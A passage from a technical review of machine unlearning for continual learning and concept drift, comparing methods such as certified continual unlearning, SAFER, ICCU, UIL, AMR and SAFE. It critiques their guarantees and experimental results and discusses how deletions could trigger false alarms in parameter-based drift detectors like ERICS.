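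They also repeated the experiment with parts of the method switched off. Accuracy on the deleted class fell to 5.2% without the reset and to 7.1% without the step on contested weights, so neither made a clear difference. It stayed at 96% without the repair phase and at 95% with an unmasked repair. In this experiment, the masked repair therefore caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, although they attribute removal to the other two steps. They write that masking removes "the deleted classes' output mass, not their training influence", so the low accuracy may largely reflect a network that has learned to avoid one label. The reset mattered more in a separate test on a network trained only once, where accuracy on the deleted class was still 34.5% without it.

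LwU stores no old examples, but the operator must still supply a sample of the retained data. Accuracy on the deleted class fell to about 6% when the sample contained 10% of the retained data, but stayed at 63% when it contained 1%. An operator who discards data after each task, as continual learning often assumes, may have no sample to supply.

LwU has no certificate either, but the example-by-example attack is a more demanding test than those applied to UnCLe. On networks trained once on CIFAR-100, the attack scored between 52 and 55 against LwU. On touch and motion recordings from 20 people operating a virtual tool, it scored 71 and 75 against LwU and at least 70 against every other method. Those recordings are nearly unique to each person, so they resemble the data in real privacy requests more closely than photographs of common objects do.

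### A certificate for continual learning

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, extended certified unlearning to a sequence of tasks. Their learner trains on each new dataset D_t while staying close to its previous weights:

w_t = argmin_w { average loss on D_t + (λ/2) · ‖w − w_{t−1}‖² }.

A larger λ protects old tasks more strongly. After each task, the operator may receive requests to delete any earlier tasks. The operator then publishes a copy of the model with noise added. This copy must meet the usual (ε, δ) limit when compared with what the operator would have published after training only on the remaining tasks. The limit must hold at every time t, for every sequence of datasets and every permitted history of requests.

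This protects against someone who sees one published model. It does not cover the noise-free internal model that the operator keeps for further training, or limit what someone could learn by comparing several published versions. The guarantee for convex online learners, by contrast, jointly covers all outputs between consecutive deletion requests.

The theory assumes that training stays inside a ball around the initial weights. Inside this ball, the loss must not change too steeply, its curvature must lie between two constants, μ and M, and each task must have a best model. Very wide networks can meet such conditions because their weights barely move during training, but ordinary networks may not.

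The lower constant μ may be negative, so the loss need not be convex. In that case, λ must exceed −μ, which makes each penalised training problem convex. Hu, Duan and Zhang also assume that the learner solves each of these problems exactly.

They split the error after deletion into the error of continual learning itself and the extra loss from unlearning. λ sets a trade-off between the two, because a larger λ protects old tasks but can also preserve more of the deleted one. Each further task multiplies the gap between the model and its retrained counterpart by at most γ, which here equals λ/(λ + μ). With μ = 1 and λ = 1, γ is ½, and at most about 3% of a deleted task's effect on the weights remains after five further tasks. With λ = 9, γ is 0.9 and up to 59% may remain.

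For a non-convex loss, μ is below zero and γ is greater than 1. With μ = −0.2 and λ = 1, γ is 1.25, so the bound triples over five tasks. The real gap may still shrink, but the noise has to be large enough to cover the bound. So although the theory applies to non-convex models, it doesn't show that the influence of old tasks on them fades.

The gradient-based method relies on this fading. Like the passive method for convex online learners, it only adds noise to hide the remaining gap. It needs almost no extra storage, but the noise can badly damage the model when the deleted task is recent. The Hessian-based method uses second derivatives of the loss to estimate the retrained model and moves towards it before adding noise. This leaves a smaller gap to hide and a lower unlearning loss, but it requires storing curvature information, and a full matrix of second derivatives for a million weights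 has a trillion entries. Hu, Duan and Zhang therefore propose a hybrid that also uses the gradient-based method to reduce this storage while keeping the model's performance after deletion. The combination makes sense because noise alone does the least damage for old tasks, so correction matters most for recent ones.

### Do deletions last?

A certificate that holds at every t also covers later deletions, but methods that rest on tests need a separate check. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) took a network already trained on CIFAR-100 and deleted three classes in each of three rounds. They use "knowledge erosion" for a fall in accuracy on retained data as deletions accumulate, and "forgetting reversal" for a model recognising deleted data again after a later deletion.

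| Method | Retained, after round 1 | Retained, after round 3 | First deleted classes, after round 1 | Same classes, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 76.6% | 77.2% | 0% | 0% |
| SSD | 68.5% | 37.9% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Boundary Shrink | 63.2% | 51.7% | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| NegGrad | 64.3% | 64.7% | 16.3% | 68.8% |
| SalUn | 72.0% | 71.6% | 1.3% | 16.1% |
| SCRUB | 77.2% | 78.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
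| SAFER | 75.7% | 77.3% | 0% | 0% |

The two failures are largely separate. With SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, the model lost nearly half its retained accuracy, though results varied greatly between runs. With NegGrad, which raises the model's error on the forget set, the model kept its retained accuracy but regained most of its ability to recognise the first deleted classes. Park and colleagues attribute this reversal to each new deletion shifting the model's boundaries between classes, which can put old deleted images back on the side of their original label.

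Their own method, SAFER, keeps the internal representations of each retained class close together and far from those of other classes. It also trains the model to score each deleted image's original label below at least one retained label. If a whole class is deleted, a model retrained without it would also misclassify its images. But if only one person's photograph is deleted and its class remains, a retrained model would often still classify the photograph correctly, so a forced error could reveal that somebody had asked for its deletion.

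SAFER has no certificate, and the experiment included no new training data between deletions. SCRUB was stable under these conditions, but it lost most of its retained accuracy in tests by Adhikari and colleagues where new tasks arrived between deletions.

Image generators show a similar reversal. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, deleted 50 training images one after another. The model's reconstructions of the first deleted image became less like the original, then in some runs partly regained their similarity to it. To prevent this, their method records how each deletion changed the model's response to noisy copies of the deleted image, and penalises later updates that reverse the change. After 50 deletions from a model of celebrity faces, similarity to the deleted images averaged 0.397, against 0.411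 for the best comparable method, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

The method also has to keep some of those noisy copies, which is hard to reconcile with a request to erase the image. As Jeong and colleagues warn, failing to reproduce an image doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded. NegGrad reduced similarity to 0.113, but by then it had ruined the model's ability to generate any faces.

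### Refusing to answer

For language models, *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) avoids both failures by leaving the weights unchanged. It groups the texts in each deletion request by topic, and a language model writes a short refusal rule for each group. ICCU then discards the texts but keeps the rules and a numerical summary of each group. When a user's question resembles one of the groups, a language model checks it against the relevant rules and refuses if one applies. New requests only add rules, so the order of requests doesn't matter and they cannot change the model's other knowledge.

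Pan and Wang processed three requests in turn, covering hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Afterwards, ICCU refused 93% to 97% of questions on these subjects and about 3% of general knowledge test questions. A simpler filter, which asks a language model whether a question falls in the forbidden area, refused 33% to 76% of the hazardous questions and 15% to 28% of the general ones.

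These rates measure suppression, because the influence of the training data remains in the weights. Anyone who can run the model without the rules can still get answers that draw on that data. In one version of ICCU, the model drafts an answer to every question that reaches the rule check, and the system replaces the draft with a refusal if a rule applies. The operator can also cancel a deletion by removing its rules, which works only because the model still has the knowledge.

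## Does unlearning help or hinder a model when the data drifts?

Unlearning can help a model keep up with drifting data, because removing old data can take less computation than retraining on the rest. In one set of tests, this made updates about three times faster, but the model recovered from some changes sooner and from others much later. Unlearning could also hinder a model by misleading the drift detector, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

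### Removing the oldest data

A common way to handle drift is to train on a sliding window of the latest L chunks of the stream. When a new chunk arrives, the operator drops the oldest and trains a fresh model on the window. The model then contains nothing from older data, but every new chunk requires a full training run.

In *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues replace the training run with two steps that need less computation. Their method, UIL, unlearns the oldest chunk and then trains the existing model on the newest one. To unlearn a chunk, UIL computes the gradient of the loss on it and uses the curvature of the loss to estimate what the model's parameters would be without that chunk. A small random sample is enough to estimate the curvature, so UIL does not have to process the whole window.

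For chunks of m points, the number of gradient evaluations per parameter is roughly

Retraining: L · m · E_ret
UIL: (1 + E_inc) · m + k · i,

where E_ret and E_inc are the numbers of passes over the data for retraining and updating, k is the size of the random sample, and i is the number of iterations used to estimate the curvature. Take 10 chunks of 500 points, with 20 passes for retraining and 2 for updating, and 10 iterations on 100 samples. Retraining then needs 100,000 evaluations and UIL 2,500. Doubling the window would double the first number and leave the second unchanged.

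The measured gain was smaller. UIL took 2.04 to 2.19 seconds per batch, compared with 6.27 to 6.67 for retraining. It saved little memory, because the operator must keep each chunk until unlearning it.

### How far the model can stray

Woźniak and colleagues also bound the accuracy lost by not retraining. They consider a sudden change, after which all new chunks come from a new distribution. At each step, two errors push the model away from its retrained counterpart: the unlearning is imperfect, and training on only the newest chunk makes the model forget some of the others. If these errors together add at most δ to the distance, it is at most Lδ after L steps, when the window holds only new data. The expected loss on new data is then at most

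(β/2)(Lδ)²

above that of the retrained model, where β is the largest curvature of the loss. Doubling the window therefore quadruples the bound.

The proof assumes δ rather than deriving it. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, which excludes the neural network used in the experiments, and a starting model that exactly matches a retrained one. The proof does not rule out the distance growing by δ at every later step, and Woźniak and colleagues recommend an occasional full retraining for long windows.

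If the distribution stays the same, the error can level off, because training on each new chunk moves the model back towards the best one. For example, if each round of training removes a tenth of the model's distance from the best one, and unlearning and forgetting each add 0.01, the distance settles at 0.19.

### Faster recovery from noise, slower from new meanings

Woźniak and colleagues tested UIL with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on four streams. Two used images of handwritten digits from MNIST that suddenly became noisy or noise-free. The other two used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and switched which types of clothing belonged to the "fashionable" class. The table shows how many chunks each method needed to recover.

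| Change | Retraining | UIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits become noisy | 17.00 | 6.33 |
| Noisy digits become clean | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Clothing classes change meaning | 10.33 | 13.00 |
| The same change in reverse | 13.33 | 47.00 |

Woźniak and colleagues suggest that approximate unlearning works less well when drift changes the structure of the classes. A noisy image of a 7 still shows a 7, so most of what the network learned earlier remains useful. But when a class changes meaning, the network has to reverse what it learned, which a freshly trained network doesn't have to do.

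It is unclear how much the unlearning step contributed to the faster recoveries. After a sudden change, a sliding window still contains mostly old data, whereas UIL's last step trains only on new data. A model that trained on each new chunk without unlearning might also have recovered quickly, but the experiments did not include one. The study also reports how far accuracy fell, but at least one of its figures must be wrong, because the average fall for retraining on one stream (17.73%) is larger than the maximum (0.41%).

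Woźniak and colleagues present UIL as the first use of unlearning against drift. *Unsupervised Unlearning of Concept Drift with Autoencoders* (2022) used the word earlier, but for unlearning the drift itself. UIL is faster than sliding-window retraining, but it does not guarantee, as retraining does, that an expired record has no influence on the model.

### An exact version for linear regression

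For linear regression, a learner can remove the oldest data exactly. *Online Forgetting Process for Linear Regression Models* (Li, Wang and Cheng, 2020) covers the case where users let a company use their data only for a limited period. The learner keeps the latest s points and deletes the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

Ordinary least squares depends on the data only through two sums, Φ = Σ x xᵀ and Σ y x, where x is a list of d input values and y is the response. Subtracting the oldest point's terms from both sums gives the same model as retraining on the points left in the window. This works because, unlike the updates in online gradient descent, the terms of a sum do not depend on one another.

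This makes the learner less accurate. It never has more than s points to learn from, so its error stops shrinking and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The regret bound is of order √(d/s) · T, so quadrupling the window length halves it. When Li and colleagues gave the learner two to four new points for each deletion, its regret grew more slowly than T.

The analysis by Li and colleagues assumes that the true relationship between x and y never changes. Old data is then as useful as new data, and deleting it can only make the model less accurate. Under drift, the same deletions would also remove misleading data, but Li and colleagues did not study that case.

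### Finding old data that contradicts the new

UIL and the regression method both choose which data to delete by its age, whereas Nguyen and colleagues proposed removing old data that contradicts the new. The closest attempt at this is *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025). Its method, AMR, updates the store of old examples that a replay method keeps.

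When a known class reappears, AMR uses a separate, fixed network to measure how uncertain the classification is for each stored and new image of that class. If the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores exceeds a threshold, AMR replaces all stored images of that class with new ones.

Replay methods usually replace stored examples at random, which is too slow after a sudden change. Suppose a store of 500 images covers ten classes equally, and 100 new images arrive for a class that has drifted. Ashrafee and colleagues estimate that random replacement would remove only about 10 of that class's 50 old images. In their experiments, AMR used far fewer labels than relearning from a full set of new labelled images and roughly matched its accuracy. They also found drift did more damage when the store was larger, possibly because a larger store keeps outdated images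 for longer.

AMR does not remove the old images' influence from the network's weights or check whether an old image contradicts the new ones. Ashrafee and colleagues illustrate drift with a class of kittens that grow into adult cats. A picture of a kitten still shows a cat, but AMR would discard it with the rest of the class. Neither AMR nor UIL distinguishes such images from ones whose labels are now wrong.

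### When deletions shift the data

Deletion requests can themselves change the distribution of the training data. If most requests come from one group of people, that group's share of the retained data falls. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* introduces SAFE, a method by Shen, Zhang and colleagues that uses this idea to handle a long series of requests without returning to the original data.

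SAFE estimates what a retrained model would predict for each deleted example by adjusting the original model's predictions with two factors. The first is the change in each class's share of the data. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, deleting 2,500 images from one class lowers its share from 10% to 5.3%, so the factor is 0.53. The second factor reflects how the deletions changed the range of images within the class. To estimate it, SAFE reduces each image to a few numbers and treats these as Gaussian, so it can update their mean and covariance by subtracting the deleted images.

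SAFE then takes one step from the original model, meant to keep the loss on the retained data low and to move predictions on the deleted data towards the adjusted ones. To keep the loss low, SAFE needs only the total gradient over the original data, from which it subtracts the gradients of deleted examples. To move the predictions, it uses every example deleted so far, so the operator has to keep the records that people asked it to erase.

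Shen and colleagues state the following bound for T requests:

Σ (R_t(w_t) − R_t(w_t*)) ≤ O(√T + V_T), where V_T = Σ ‖w_t* − w_{t−1}*‖.

Here w_t is SAFE's model after request t, and w_t* is the ideal retrained model. The risk R_t combines the loss on the retained data with the difference between the two models' predictions on the deleted data. V_T is the total distance the ideal model moves. The bound therefore concerns the model's performance and does not prove deletion.

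It also cannot hold as generally as Shen and colleagues state it. Suppose the first request moves the ideal model a long way and later requests barely change it, so V_T stays nearly constant. SAFE starts every update from the original model and, apart from the added noise, moves it a fixed distance, which is smaller for larger T under the theorem's settings. The model can then stay far from the ideal one in every round, so its total excess risk grows in proportion to T.

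In a separate part of the theorem, Shen and colleagues claim that the noise SAFE adds provides (ε, δ)-unlearning. The proof is one sentence that refers to a standard differential privacy result. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem's noise variance is about 4.8W per parameter, where W bounds the length of the whole parameter vector. That much noise would ruin a network with millions of parameters. Shen and colleagues report no ε for their experiments.

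Their main experiments deleted 400 random images in each of 20 rounds. The table shows average accuracy on two of the four image datasets.

| Dataset and method | Retained images | Deleted images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 97.6% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SAFE | 94.5% | 92.5% | 88.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, retraining | 75.6% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SAFE | 49.6% | 47.7% | 42.2% |

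SAFE took 2.55 seconds per request on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.90 for the next fastest method. Its accuracy on deleted images was also close to that of retraining. But on Tiny ImageNet, a retrained model was 33 percentage points more accurate on retained images than on deleted ones, while the gap for SAFE was only 2 points. SAFE came close to retraining on deleted images mainly by losing accuracy on all the training images, so the similar score is weak evidence that it forgot the deleted ones in particular.

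### Unusual forget sets

Random deletions leave the distribution almost unchanged, so they barely test a method built around distribution shift. Shen and colleagues also deleted one class gradually, which does shift the distribution. On handwritten digits, SAFE's average accuracy on the shrinking class was 39%, compared with 93% for retraining, so it forgot the class far too early. None of the forget sets consisted of outliers, the case Nguyen and colleagues had raised.

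In Li and colleagues' regression analysis, the harm from deleting a point depends on xᵀΦ⁻¹x, which measures how poorly the rest of the window covers that point and is therefore high for outliers. Suppose each input activates just one of 100 features. If five points in the window share a feature, this quantity is 1/5 for each, and deleting one leaves four for estimating the feature's effect. If only one point has the feature, the quantity is 1, and deleting that point leaves no information about the feature. As points enter and leave the window, the model may repeatedly lose and regain the ability to estimate some effects. Li and colleagues stabilise the model by penalising large coefficients, and they adjust the penalty to the noise in the window.

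### Could a deletion look like drift?

The survey's concern about drift detection applies most directly to detectors that monitor a model's parameters. One of these is ERICS, which Haug and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams*, designed for models that learn online. ERICS represents each parameter as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If σ stays constant, the score that one parameter contributes at each update is

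(μ_t − μ_{t−1})² / (2σ²).

ERICS averages the scores over the last M updates. It raises an alarm if this average has risen by more than a threshold over the last W updates. The threshold shrinks towards zero until the next alarm.

If ordinary updates move a single parameter by 0.1σ and a deletion moves it by σ, the deletion raises the score from 0.005 to 0.5. With M and W both at 50, the average rises by about 0.01, which is enough to cause a false alarm if the threshold has fallen below that.

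The false alarm can then hide real drift. After each alarm, ERICS raises the threshold to the size of the change it just detected, here 0.01. At the decay rate Haug and Kasneci suggest as a starting point, the threshold takes about 100 updates to fall to 0.006. Until then, ERICS misses real drift that raises the average by less than 0.006.

Noise added for certified deletion would have the same effect, because the score depends only on how far a parameter moves. The noise may even be the bigger problem, because it has to be large enough for the worst case.

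Haug and Kasneci tested ERICS on streams without deletions, where it detected drift with a shorter average delay than six detectors that monitor a model's predictions. But they found that parameter changes unrelated to drift can also trigger it. ERICS raised alarms while the model was first learning, and they excluded the first 80 batches when evaluating all the detectors.

The detectors in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) monitor the model's error rate or confidence, so a deletion affects them only if it changes the model's predictions. A model badly damaged by unlearning would trigger an alarm even without drift. AMR's detector avoids this problem by using a separate network that unlearning never changes. However, it compares new images with stored ones, so deleting many unusual images from the store could still change its result.

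Unlearning also undermines the usual guarantees for drift detectors. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) defines a detector as a function of data from the stream. A valid detector keeps the chance of a false alarm below a set level, given enough data, and has a chance above that level of raising an alarm when there is drift. With ERICS, a deletion request can change whether the same stream produces an alarm, so such a guarantee would not apply.

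The harm from a false drift alarm depends on how the learner responds. Learners often retrain on recent data after an alarm, and so lose older data that was still valid. But *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues that even inaccurate detection may be useful, since it can make a learner replace its models often enough to forget old concepts. If the operator has already removed the deleted records from the recent data, retraining from scratch also removes any influence they still had on the model.

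Woźniak and colleagues plan to link drift detection more closely to unlearning by having a detector pause UIL when drift stops. The detector would monitor the model's internal representations, which unlearning also changes. It could therefore flag UIL's own updates as drift and keep UIL running.

ERICS compares successive states of the model, so a simple precaution would be for the operator to leave out the comparison that spans a deletion. If the deletion added noise, the model would still move back towards its earlier position over later updates, but in much smaller steps. In the example, if each update undid a tenth of the remaining displacement, these steps together would add only about 5% as much to the scores as the original jump.
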